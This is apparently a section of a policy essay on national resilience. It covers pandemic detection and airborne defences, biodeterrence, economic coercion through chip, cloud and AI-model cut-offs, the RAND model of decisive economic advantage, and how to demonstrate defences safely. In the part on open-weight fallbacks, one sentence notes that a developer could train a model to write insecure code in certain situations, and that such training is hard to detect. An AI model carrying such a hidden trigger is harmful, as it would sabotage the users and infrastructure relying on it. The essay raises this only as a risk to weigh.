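It is less clear which system to build. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* compares systems based on patients' symptoms, wearable devices and environmental samples, and warns that decision-makers lack evidence on how cost relates to performance. One option is to sample aircraft toilets for diseases spread by travellers. McLaren (2026) notes in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viruses than on whom researchers sample.

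Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow quickly. If each case infects six others about five days later, a warning ten days sooner leaves a government with one thirty-sixth as many new cases. However, officials have to act on the warning. The Center for Health Security (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, describes a gap between detecting a threat and acting on it that affects every such system, including those still in development. A health minister is unlikely to close an airport because of one unusual genetic sequence. American officials have had a similar problem with BioWatch, a network of air sensors set up after the 2001 attacks. According to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it still produced persistent false alarms after two decades, and staff had to carry its filters to a laboratory.

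### Respirators, clean air and germicidal light

An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, filters out at least 95% of test particles. It works against any airborne disease if people have one and wear it properly. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need in a severe pandemic year. Reusable respirators would make large stocks more affordable. If one cost €30, Finland could buy one for each of its 5.6 million people for about €170 million.

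Masks protect a whole population much less than their ratings indicate. In a large trial in rural Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic, Jason Abaluck and colleagues raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by only about 9%. Most people in the trial still wore no mask, and those who did had cloth or surgical masks, which leak more than respirators.

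Air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light work even when people forget their masks. Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, barely penetrates skin or eyes, so it can be used in occupied rooms. Ewan Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that far-UVC lamps removed about 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber. But in a randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, germicidal ultraviolet lamps did not significantly reduce infections on the main measure, though another analysis found a modest reduction. People can still infect each other at close range or in rooms without lamps, and installing lamps or filters in every school and office would take years.

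### How partial defences could add up

An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if each infects fewer. Suppose each case would normally infect six others, and that protective equipment cuts spread by 60%, air cleaning by 50% and isolating sick people by 30%. These figures are arbitrary.

6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.84

Equipment alone would reduce the number of people each case infects from six to 2.4. Adding air cleaning would reduce it to 1.2, so the outbreak would still grow, but adding isolation would bring it down to 0.84. A thousand cases would then lead to 840 new ones, then about 706, and new cases would halve roughly every four rounds of infection.

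Whether an outbreak grows or shrinks can depend on how many people use the equipment. If only 60% of people used it, the share who take precautions in Buterin's imagined pandemic, it might cut spread by 36%, compared with 60% if everyone used it. Each case would then infect about 1.34 others. About 87% of people would have to use the equipment for the outbreak to shrink. Even that might not be enough everywhere, because people who refuse often live and work with others who refuse.

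The effects may also overlap instead of multiplying, since respirators and air cleaning tend to protect people in the same places. If two of the six infections happen at home, where people take off their respirators and have no air cleaner, only the other four are reduced, to 0.8. That makes 2.8 in total, which isolation reduces to 1.96, so the outbreak would almost double with every round.

### Defences that have to wait

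Respirators and clean air work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet. Developers can usually design tests and vaccines only after they know what the disease is.

| Defence | Does it work before anyone identifies the disease? | How soon can it help? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Yes | Within days, if the network exists | Officials may hesitate to act |
| Respirators | Yes, if the disease is airborne | At once, from stocks | People have to wear them |
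| Air filters and germicidal light | Yes, if the disease is airborne | At once, where already installed | Less help at close range |
| Rapid tests | No | Weeks to months | They miss some infections |
| Vaccines | Rarely | Months | Trials, production and refusal |
| Treatments | Sometimes, if an existing drug works | At once, or after years of research | Supplies may run short |

Rapid tests give a result in about 15 minutes, but the United States authorised its first rapid antigen test for Covid-19 four months after scientists published the virus's genome. A 2022 Cochrane review found that such tests detected about 73% of infections in people with symptoms and 55% in people without them. A government that isolated only those who tested positive would therefore miss many who could infect others.

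Stockpiles and factory capacity limit the supply of vaccines even when the disease is familiar. In 2024 American officials said that manufacturers could supply 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days. Each person needs two doses, so this would cover fewer than one in five Americans.

Broad defences can slow an outbreak while a vaccine is developed. Suppose respirators and air cleaning keep the average number of people each case infects at 1.2, and each round of infection takes five days. Without immunity, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases would produce about 3,800 new cases per round after 100 days, but about 14 million after 325 days, roughly how long the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine took. Developing a vaccine in 100 days could therefore prevent the outbreak from overwhelming hospitals.

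### Whether AI can shorten the wait

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. In a reply published by Anthropic, its CEO Dario Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that AI could soon help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would remain "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He had made a similar argument in January, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, that disease agents spread on their own, whereas defenders have to detect them and then vaccinate and treat people.

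This asymmetry is a strong reason not to rely on vaccines alone, but it applies much less to filters and respirators that are already in place. Attackers may also need longer than Amodei fears. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is hands-on expertise, which written instructions can't fully convey. Iraq worked on them for two decades with meagre results, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed after six years. But she was writing in 2024, and AI has become much better at biology since. The expertise barrier would probably matter least to a state that led in AI and already had many skilled biologists.

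AI companies are also trying to help defenders. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026, and launched Rosalind Biodefense a month later to give selected developers access to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes several early uses:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity plans to test the model in software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.
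- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether it can help scientists identify better candidates for treatments.
- CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, will have access as it works on its "100 Days Mission" to speed up vaccines for new epidemics.

It is too early to say how much time these projects will save. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, so faster design would have saved almost no time. Trials and production took most of the remaining time. AI might help more with an unfamiliar virus, because researchers do not yet know which part of it to target, or with drugs, which usually take longer to find. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that progress also depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and trust. It also proposes using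 AI to improve respirators and clean-air technology, which might be a better investment for a country that expects little warning.

OpenAI's plan also allows it to narrow or revoke access as circumstances change. A country under American pressure could therefore lose access to the model during an epidemic, but its own filters would keep working.

### Giving up or choosing another disease

American officials hope that biodefence will deter attacks. National Defense University published *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) in March. Tune (2026), in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*, reports that its launch focused on "denial defense", a coordinated effort to convince rivals that a biological attack would bring them no strategic advantage. Another aim was to keep the United States from becoming vulnerable to "biological blackmail".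 But the keynote speaker, the defence official Robert Kadlec, also threatened punishment, saying that anyone who used biological weapons would regret it.

National Defense University's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2* makes a plausible case for denial, arguing that rivals are less likely to use biological weapons if they see credible evidence that defenders could quickly limit the effects. An article in War on the Rocks says that technologies from the Covid-19 pandemic have made this more achievable than ever. However, *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, also from the university, considers denial too reactive, because even advanced systems may fail to detect a new agent and countermeasures take time to develop and distribute.

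A capable state could also choose a weapon that the defences don't cover, so defences reduce its leverage only if they weaken its best remaining option. Suppose the state has five options, each worth 100 to it as a threat. If a vaccine reduces the value of one to 10, the state can switch to another and lose nothing. If respirators and clean air halve the value of four airborne options, it still has the fifth, which might threaten crops or livestock.

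Research on defences can help an attacker choose a weapon. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity* describes a hypothetical case with ten possible attacks, nine of which scientists could counter in an emergency. Before anyone does the research, an attacker has a one in ten chance of picking the attack without a remedy. If scientists study all ten in advance and publish the results, the attacker knows which one to pick. The post therefore favours broad defences, though it also suggests that blocking some weapons might make a government abandon its whole programme. Commenters disagree about how easily a state would switch weapons, since scientists who have spent their careers on one disease may fight to keep its funding.

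There is little direct evidence of what governments would do, but rivals are likely to judge a country's defences partly by how it handled its last pandemic. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists five conditions for credible denial: rapid detection, a public health system that can cope with a long emergency, an agile pharmaceutical industry, coordination at all levels of government, and public cooperation. She concludes from Covid-19 that the United States lacks them, and warns that claiming to be ready when defences are weak could encourage others to develop biological weapons.

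Narrow defences alone will probably not deter a state with many options, but broad ones have a better chance. Even if they fail to deter, a government whose hospitals have respirators and whose public buildings have clean air can more easily refuse a demand while scientists work on a vaccine.

### When biodefence looks like a weapons programme

Scientists often need dangerous pathogens to test vaccines against them, and a weapons programme would need the same pathogens. A rival that sees a guarded laboratory and a new vaccine may wonder whether the vaccine is meant for defence or to protect its developers from a pathogen they plan to use as a weapon.

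Governments have misjudged other countries' biological weapons programmes before, with serious consequences. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts that the United States started its own programme during the Second World War partly because it feared a German one, although Hitler had banned such weapons. In 2003 the American government justified its invasion of Iraq partly with false claims about mobile weapons laboratories. American intelligence was wrong in both cases, and other countries could make similar mistakes about American biodefence.

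Some governments may also have political reasons to make accusations. Russia has long claimed that American-funded public health laboratories in former Soviet states hide weapons work, and in 2022 it took the claims to the United Nations Security Council. More openness could make other countries less likely to believe such accusations, though it would not satisfy a government that benefits from making them.

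Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends putting civilian health agencies in charge, since military control invites suspicion. But the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the American framework of March 2026, and one of the framework's three pillars relies on the programme that funded the laboratories Russia criticises.

Air filters in schools and respirators in hospitals require no work with dangerous pathogens, so they give a rival less reason for suspicion than secret vaccine research does. Sharing vaccines would also help, because protecting its own people gives a state less advantage over a rival with the same protection. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, since preventing them is in China's interest too.

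## Resilience against economic coercion

A country with hardened networks and good biodefence may still buy its chips, cloud services and AI models from the state it fears. That state could put pressure on it in several ways:

- It could refuse to sell new chips, or the machines for making them.
- It could cut off cloud services, or AI models that run in its own data centres.
- It could withhold updates, so that software already in use gradually becomes less secure.
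- It could sell AI-produced goods and services so cheaply that the country's own firms close, and attach conditions once nobody else makes them.

Reserves and substitutes can protect a country from a cut-off. They help much less if the leader simply makes better and cheaper products.

### Chips keep working, but remote models can stop at once

Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that a country has 100,000 AI chips, loses 5% of them to failure each year, and normally buys 50,000 new ones a year. One year into an embargo, it would have 95,000 chips instead of 145,000. After three years, it would have about 86,000 instead of 228,000, and the missing chips would have been the newest and fastest. Its banks and hospitals could use AI much as before, but its researchers would fall further behind every year. The government would have time to look for other suppliers before the damage became severe.

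A customer of a remote AI model sends questions to the supplier's computers and never holds the model, so the supplier can end the service within minutes. Suppliers can stop cloud services just as quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

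Installed chips would lose their advantage if they needed regular permission to run, as in Buterin's plan for an emergency pause. A country that bought such chips would want a say in who grants permission.

### The Mythos cut-off of June 2026

At the end of May 2026, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. ENISA could not start at once, because the EU first had to set up security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

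On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

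Access came back in stages:

- Some organisations never lost it. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that about 200 had been using an earlier preview of Mythos, and that some, including Cisco, kept it.
- On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026).
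- On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.
- ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports.

The order was not an attempt to coerce Europe, since the US government demanded nothing from it. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. But the episode showed how quickly Washington could act and whose access it would restore first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also kept the right to reimpose the controls, and some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

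How much defenders lost is harder to determine. Anthropic argued that the disputed technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. So a defender could switch to another model for routine work. The best model matters most for flaws that only it can find, which are also the flaws a hostile leader would exploit.

Europe also benefits when American companies use such models to patch software that everyone shares. But those companies are unlikely to check a regional health service's own booking system. European defenders could reduce their dependence by running the leader's models on this kind of software while they have access, since they would keep the resulting patches, tests and proofs after a cut-off.

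### What chip and rare-earth controls achieved

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing abroad, smuggled some chips in and bought weaker versions that the rules still allowed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these weaker chips. Huawei expanded production of its own AI chips.

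Nvidia, the seller, also lost money, writing off $4.5 billion in a single quarter when the US government restricted one of its weaker chips in April 2025. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

By March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one, according to a Stanford report described by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The controls therefore did not keep Chinese models far behind, though China might have done even better without them. The controls may have limited how widely China could use AI. The same report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

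China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, took effect much faster. China processes about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and aircraft parts, and within weeks both governments eased their controls. China announced much broader controls in October but soon suspended them for a year in a deal in which the United States also made concessions.

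Chinese magnet makers lost sales, and their customers started paying for alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan had started earlier, after China held back rare earths in 2010. Japan cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60% through reserves, recycling and investment in an Australian mine, but this took most of a decade.

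The rare-earth controls won concessions because factories ran out of magnets within weeks, long before new mines could open. The chip controls were instead meant to slow China down, and they gave it years to adapt.

### The gap between reserves and substitutes

A cut-off hurts between the day reserves run out and the day substitutes arrive:

loss = monthly cost × (months until substitutes arrive − months of reserves)

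The loss is zero if the reserves last long enough. Suppose that a cut-off costs 1 billion a month.

| Reserves last | Substitutes arrive after | Months without supply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 18 months | 18 | 18 billion |
| 6 months | 18 months | 12 | 12 billion |
| 12 months | 18 months | 6 | 6 billion |
| 12 months | 12 months | 0 | 0 |

An extra month of reserves saves as much as getting substitutes a month sooner, so a government should start with whichever is cheaper. For rare earths, that is often the reserve, because a car needs only a small amount and a year's supply costs little compared with closing a factory.

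Chips lose value as better ones appear, so it makes more sense to install spare chips in a data centre than to store them in a warehouse. The data centre can use them for less urgent work and stop that work when a hospital needs the chips.

Nobody can stockpile future answers from a remote model, so a substitute has to be ready on the first day of a cut-off, though it can be less capable. If a local model can do 80% of the work, the monthly cost falls from 1 billion to 200 million, and an 18-month cut-off costs 3.6 billion instead of 18 billion.

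### Finding a substitute the leader cannot switch off

A second supplier helps only if the same government can't stop both. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan reports. A European bank that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI as its fallback would have had two suppliers subject to US government pressure. A French or Chinese fallback would offer more protection. The Chinese one would make the bank dependent on Beijing as well, but the bank would lose both services only if the two governments acted at the same time.

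Who controls domestic computing also matters. An American company must still follow American export rules at its data centre in Frankfurt. A local owner could keep running whatever it had already installed, provided the software did not need regular approval from abroad. A data centre takes years to build and uses a great deal of electricity, so small countries may do better to share one.

Open-weight models are the most practical fallback for the model itself, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At one byte each, they fit on a single server with eight H200 chips. A hospital group could buy such a server, test it every few months and switch to it on the day of a cut-off.

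These models also have weaknesses. Their developers may stop publishing new versions, and the old ones would then fall further behind. Many of the strongest models come from Chinese companies. A developer could train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and such training is very hard to detect. A state worried about Chinese AI dominance could reasonably keep a Chinese model in reserve for translating documents or summarising records in an emergency, but using it to patch power grid software would be risky.

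Allies can also pool the supplies they buy. If ten countries of equal size each hold two months' supply of a part, together they hold 20 months' supply for any one of them. The leader can then no longer easily coerce a single country by cutting it off. If the leader cuts off all ten, each has only two months' supply, but the leader loses ten customers.

Those lost sales punish the leader, but the shared reserve is more dependable because it denies the leader the result it wanted even if the leader does not mind losing the money.

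### Retaliation through the Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, relies on deterrence by punishment. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, when China was blocking Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. The law applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy.

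The Commission has up to four months to examine the case. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion, normally within ten weeks. The EU next tries to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, limit foreign companies' access to public contracts and financial markets, restrict services or exports, or suspend some intellectual property rights.

No single government can veto the decision, which makes the threat more believable. But the process can take about a year, and the Mythos cut-off lasted 19 days for most customers. The order behind the cut-off probably would not have counted as coercion anyway, because it did not ask the EU to change any policy. A leader could also try to avoid the law by citing national security and making its demands in private.

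Even the possibility of retaliation may have some effect. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days, but falling markets and talks with NATO's secretary-general may explain this just as well.

Europe could retaliate by withholding the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But a country that depends on the leader's cloud services would hesitate to provoke a second cut-off, so reserves and substitutes also make threats to retaliate more credible.

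### When an early economic lead keeps growing

A leader might not need to cut anyone off if its economy grew so fast that others could no longer compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when this would happen. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback until the follower cannot restore the balance with its own policies.

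The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work people can. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Better AI is easier to put to use, and using it provides experience that improves it further. The extra income from AI also pays for more hardware. The gap can narrow because the follower copies technology and the leader eventually runs out of new uses for AI.

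If there is enough hardware, two equations decide the outcome:

growth of quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap

growth of use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap

- *a* is negative if the quality gap shrinks by itself, because the follower catches up, and positive if it grows by itself, because the leader's AI builds better AI.
- *b* is how much experience with AI improves it.
- *c* is how much better AI speeds up its spread.
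- *d* is always negative, because the follower adopts AI too.

An early lead fades only if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*. It can't fade if *a* is positive. In one of Sytsma's examples, where AI progress stalls, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The lead fades because *ad* is about 0.06 and *bc* is only 0.005. In another, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, and *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The lead widens because *ad* is 0.04 and *bc* is 0.81, even though the follower copies quickly and there is no intelligence explosion.

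A hardware shortage slows the leader at first. But the leader can use its higher income to buy more chips and data centres than the follower can afford, so the shortage may end up protecting the lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and values drawn at random from wide ranges. Early leads tended to fade in about 21% of them. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the other 28%, the lead widened so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often leads faded, but it made the 100-fold gap more common.

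These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for *a*. They are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as a forecast. Because the range runs from −0.3 to 0.5, *a* is positive in nearly two-thirds of the draws, meaning that AI progress widens the gap by itself. The result depends largely on whether *a* is positive. About 78% of the simulations with a positive *a* reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest.

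The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI already speeds up research makes a positive *a* more plausible, but *a* also depends on how fast rivals copy the results. According to MeriTalk, American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. This suggests that rivals had kept up through copying and independent research until this spring. If AI takes over most research in 2027, that could change quickly.

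### What a weaker state can influence

Sytsma tested only measures that hold the leader back, and they began when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. One package restricted the leader's chips and supply chains, and the other limited its sales in other countries. The table shows how often each package prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have opened within the 20 years.

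| Measure | When AI progress widens the gap by itself | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips and supply chains, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Restricting chips and supply chains, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Limiting sales abroad, strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting before the gap became fivefold worked better, especially when AI progress widened the gap by itself. But restricting the leader's access to chips is project denial, and few weaker states could do it. The Netherlands has some means through ASML's machines, and China through its rare earths, but Portugal has none.

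Based on the model, a weaker state has other options. It can make *a* and *d* more negative by hiring researchers, using open-weight models, training staff and connecting data centres to the grid sooner. It can keep *b* from working entirely in the leader's favour by running models locally, so the experience its hospitals gain does not improve the leader's products. It can finance domestic or allied data centres, so less of its money pays for the leader's hardware. Sytsma did not simulate any of these options, so their effects are unknown, but none would stop the leader's AI from improving itself.

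Keeping up with the leader conflicts with defending against cut-offs, because the fastest way to keep up is often to use the leader's own AI everywhere, which makes losing it more costly. If a country's use of a remote model triples, a cut-off that used to cost 1 billion a month may cost 3 billion. The country could still use the leader's AI widely if it kept a tested local fallback for essential services.

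### Why a country cannot stockpile against competition

When a country is cut off from something it had, a good substitute returns the country roughly to where it was. A country that the leader outcompetes still has its factories and skills, but they are worth less.

Portugal's mould makers export most of what they produce. If automated factories abroad started at the same price and cut it by 20% a year, the foreign moulds would cost about a third as much after five years. A Portuguese tariff could protect sales at home, but German carmakers would still not pay three times as much for a Portuguese mould. Stockpiling moulds would not help either. A subsidy would have to cover about two-thirds of the old price by then, and it would grow every year.

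Unlike a leader with lower production costs, a leader that sells below cost to ruin competitors loses money on every sale. Other countries can impose anti-dumping duties, keep a few producers in business and wait for the leader to give up. But the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a price that looks impossibly low may still cover an AI-run factory's costs.

A very large income gap would also change the cost of defence. If the leader earned 100 times as much as the follower and spent 10% of that on hardware, one year of its hardware spending would equal ten years of the follower's entire income. The leader could outbid the follower for engineers and minerals, and could buy the follower's companies unless the follower's government blocked the sales.

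Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself let the leader compel anyone. The model also leaves out trade between the two economies. A much poorer country could still refuse a demand if it ran its own water, power and hospitals. But it would have to give up whatever the leader offered for agreeing, such as cheap medicines or access to the leader's markets, and the offer could grow every year.

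## Showing resilience without revealing weaknesses

A country that can keep its water and power running under attack deters nobody if its rivals expect it to collapse. In the simple model above, a state that believed the other countries' resilience was 0.3 instead of 0.8 expected a total of 63 instead of 38, and raced. The other countries therefore need to show evidence that their defences work, but revealing how they work may help a rival defeat them. A hospital can safely announce that it restored its records from backups within a day, but saying where it keeps the backups would show an attacker what to destroy first.

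### When armed forces reveal a secret capability

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but a rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviet government has told anyone the machine exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real problem with "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an opponent learns of them. For example, a method of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw, unlike a tank, may stop working once it is revealed, because the enemy can fix the flaw.

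*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states can gain by revealing some secret capabilities during a long peacetime competition. It focuses on how unique a capability is and how easily a rival can counter it. A state loses less by revealing a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and the rival would respond slowly.

Three Cold War cases illustrate these conditions:

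- According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command systems. It was hard to replace, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited, so the United States kept quiet.
- After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to expose Moscow's lies about the incident. This way of listening was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.
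- In the 1960s the United States hid how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring revealed it anyway, and the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s American officials were confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines, and they spoke about tracking much more openly.

Timing also matters. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that revealing a capability in a crisis often achieves little, because the rival can back down, repair its weaknesses and return two years later. In peacetime, the same information can influence what the rival decides to build. Revealing resilience in peacetime therefore suits payoff denial, since a government chooses whether to fund a bid for AI dominance long before any confrontation.

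### Applying the conditions to defences

Many resilience measures don't depend on secrecy. A hospital generator keeps running even if a foreign government knows its make and model. The risk of revealing a defence depends on whether another defence backs it up and how quickly a rival could get around it.

| | The rival could get around it quickly | The rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| Other defences do the same job | Show what it achieves but hide how it works | Show it openly |
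| Nothing else does the same job | Keep it secret | Show it cautiously and build a second defence |

The clues a bank's software uses to recognise intruders usually belong in the secret category, because an attacker who knew them could avoid them within hours. A large reserve of spare transformers can be public, but the address of each warehouse should not be. Long finds the mixed cases harder to judge, so the advice in those cells is only a starting point.

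If a rival had much better AI, some defences would move from the right-hand column to the left, because the rival could find countermeasures in weeks that once took years. Physical reserves would move least, because the rival would still have to find and destroy the transformers.

Governments can also reveal part of a defence. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review of Green and Long's work, suggests showing what a force can do while hiding the technical data. A navy might demonstrate that it can hit a ship at a certain range without explaining how the missile finds its target. A power company could likewise publish how quickly it restored supply while keeping its network map private.

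### What Locked Shields publishes

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, has run an exercise called Locked Shields since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes this year's exercise, in which more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part. Sixteen teams defended an invented country, Berylia, against about 8,000 attacks in two days. The teams had to protect simulated power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system. They also dealt with legal questions, public communication and national-level decisions.

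According to slides from Tallinn University of Technology (2024), organisers score the teams using software that checks whether each service is still available, while the attackers score stolen data and changes such as a defaced website. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2020) describes how a scoreboard combines the availability results with the other scores.

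The public sees very little of this. After the 2026 exercise, the organisers named the three best teams in no particular order, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Locked Shields 2026*. Some participants published their own results. Hungary's joint team with South Korea finished ninth, according to Szöllősy (2026) in *Locked Shields 2026*, and CZ Defence's *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields* (2026) reported that team's result. For his thesis, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, Tammsoo (2026) had access to the official final report on the 2024 exercise but identified the teams only by letter. He found that successful teams used automation well and kept their internal organisation flexible, while poor preparation and communication bottlenecks caused problems. Other defenders can use these lessons without attackers learning which country had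 the bottlenecks.

This protects the participants but makes the exercise weak evidence of any one country's resilience. Ninth place does not show how many services the Hungarian-Korean team kept running, how Hungary would have done alone, or whether a real Hungarian power company has patched its turbines.

*The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, by Max Smeets and Brita Achberger (Council on Foreign Relations), describes exercises as a useful way to signal cyber capability, since computer code can't be displayed in a military parade. But it notes that exercises rarely last more than a few days, whereas real attackers may wait months between breaking in and causing damage. The Strategist's *Resilient critical infrastructure is its own deterrence* (2025), part of a series supported by Microsoft, goes further and calls exercises "strategic demonstrations that adversaries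 notice", but gives no example of an adversary that noticed one and changed its plans.

### Five kinds of evidence

Exercises are one of several ways to make resilience visible. The table compares them, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it may leak | How someone could fake it | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exercise | Staff can handle the attacks in the scenario | Tactics and weak teams | Choose an easy scenario or rehearse it | Until staff leave or attacks change |
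| Recovery from a real incident | A service came back in a known time | Repair priorities and scarce parts | Understate the original damage | Until staff or equipment change |
| Outside audit with published totals | How many sites passed a test | Little, if nobody can identify the failures | Choose the best sites or a friendly auditor | Until the sites change their systems, so audits need repeating |
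| Visible stockpile | The goods exist | Where they are and when they would run out | Display empty boxes or expired goods | Until someone uses them or they expire |
| Mathematical proof about software | The program has no flaw of a stated class | Which properties the proof leaves out | Install a different program from the one with the proof | Until the program or its assumptions change |

Recovery from a real incident is the hardest evidence to fake, because thousands of customers can see when their power returns. The Strategist cites Estonia, which invested in distributed systems and kept copies of government data abroad after the cyberattacks of 2007, and Ukraine, whose wartime move to cloud and satellite services made Russian strikes less effective. No government wants to wait for an attack to demonstrate its strength, so it could instead ask a water company to disconnect its control computers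 for a day and run the pumps by hand while outside engineers watch. This is more convincing than a simulation, but some customers could lose water.

An auditor can test a claim about a whole country without publishing a list of targets. Suppose a government says 80% of its water companies can restore service within two days. An auditor picks 20 at random, tests them and finds that 16 pass. If the true share were only 30%, fewer than one in 100,000 such samples would contain 16 or more passes. The auditor can publish the total and tell only the four failing companies how they did. The calculation doesn't hold if the government chooses the companies, so the auditor could draw them in a public lottery shortly before the tests. A rival may still distrust a domestic auditor, but a neutral foreign one would learn sensitive details.

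Anthropic's published totals for software flaws work in a similar way. They show a large backlog of unpatched flaws, but not which programs an attacker should try. Publishing honest totals can therefore make defences look worse as well as better.

The most useful thing for a rival to know about a stockpile is when it will run out. If a country announces that it has exactly 60 days of fuel, an attacker knows to plan for 70. Announcing "at least 60 days" is safer, provided that inspectors can confirm the minimum.

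A rival can check a published proof for itself, but it can't easily confirm that the water company installed the proved version of the program. Every change to the program may also require a new proof.

### Why recovery is safer to show

A country could try to convince its rival that its own software has no exploitable flaws. Apart from formal verification, the usual evidence is that skilled people searched and found none. That is unlikely to convince a rival with better AI, which might find a flaw they missed, and one flaw is enough to disprove the claim. Inviting the rival to search would reveal any remaining flaws to it.

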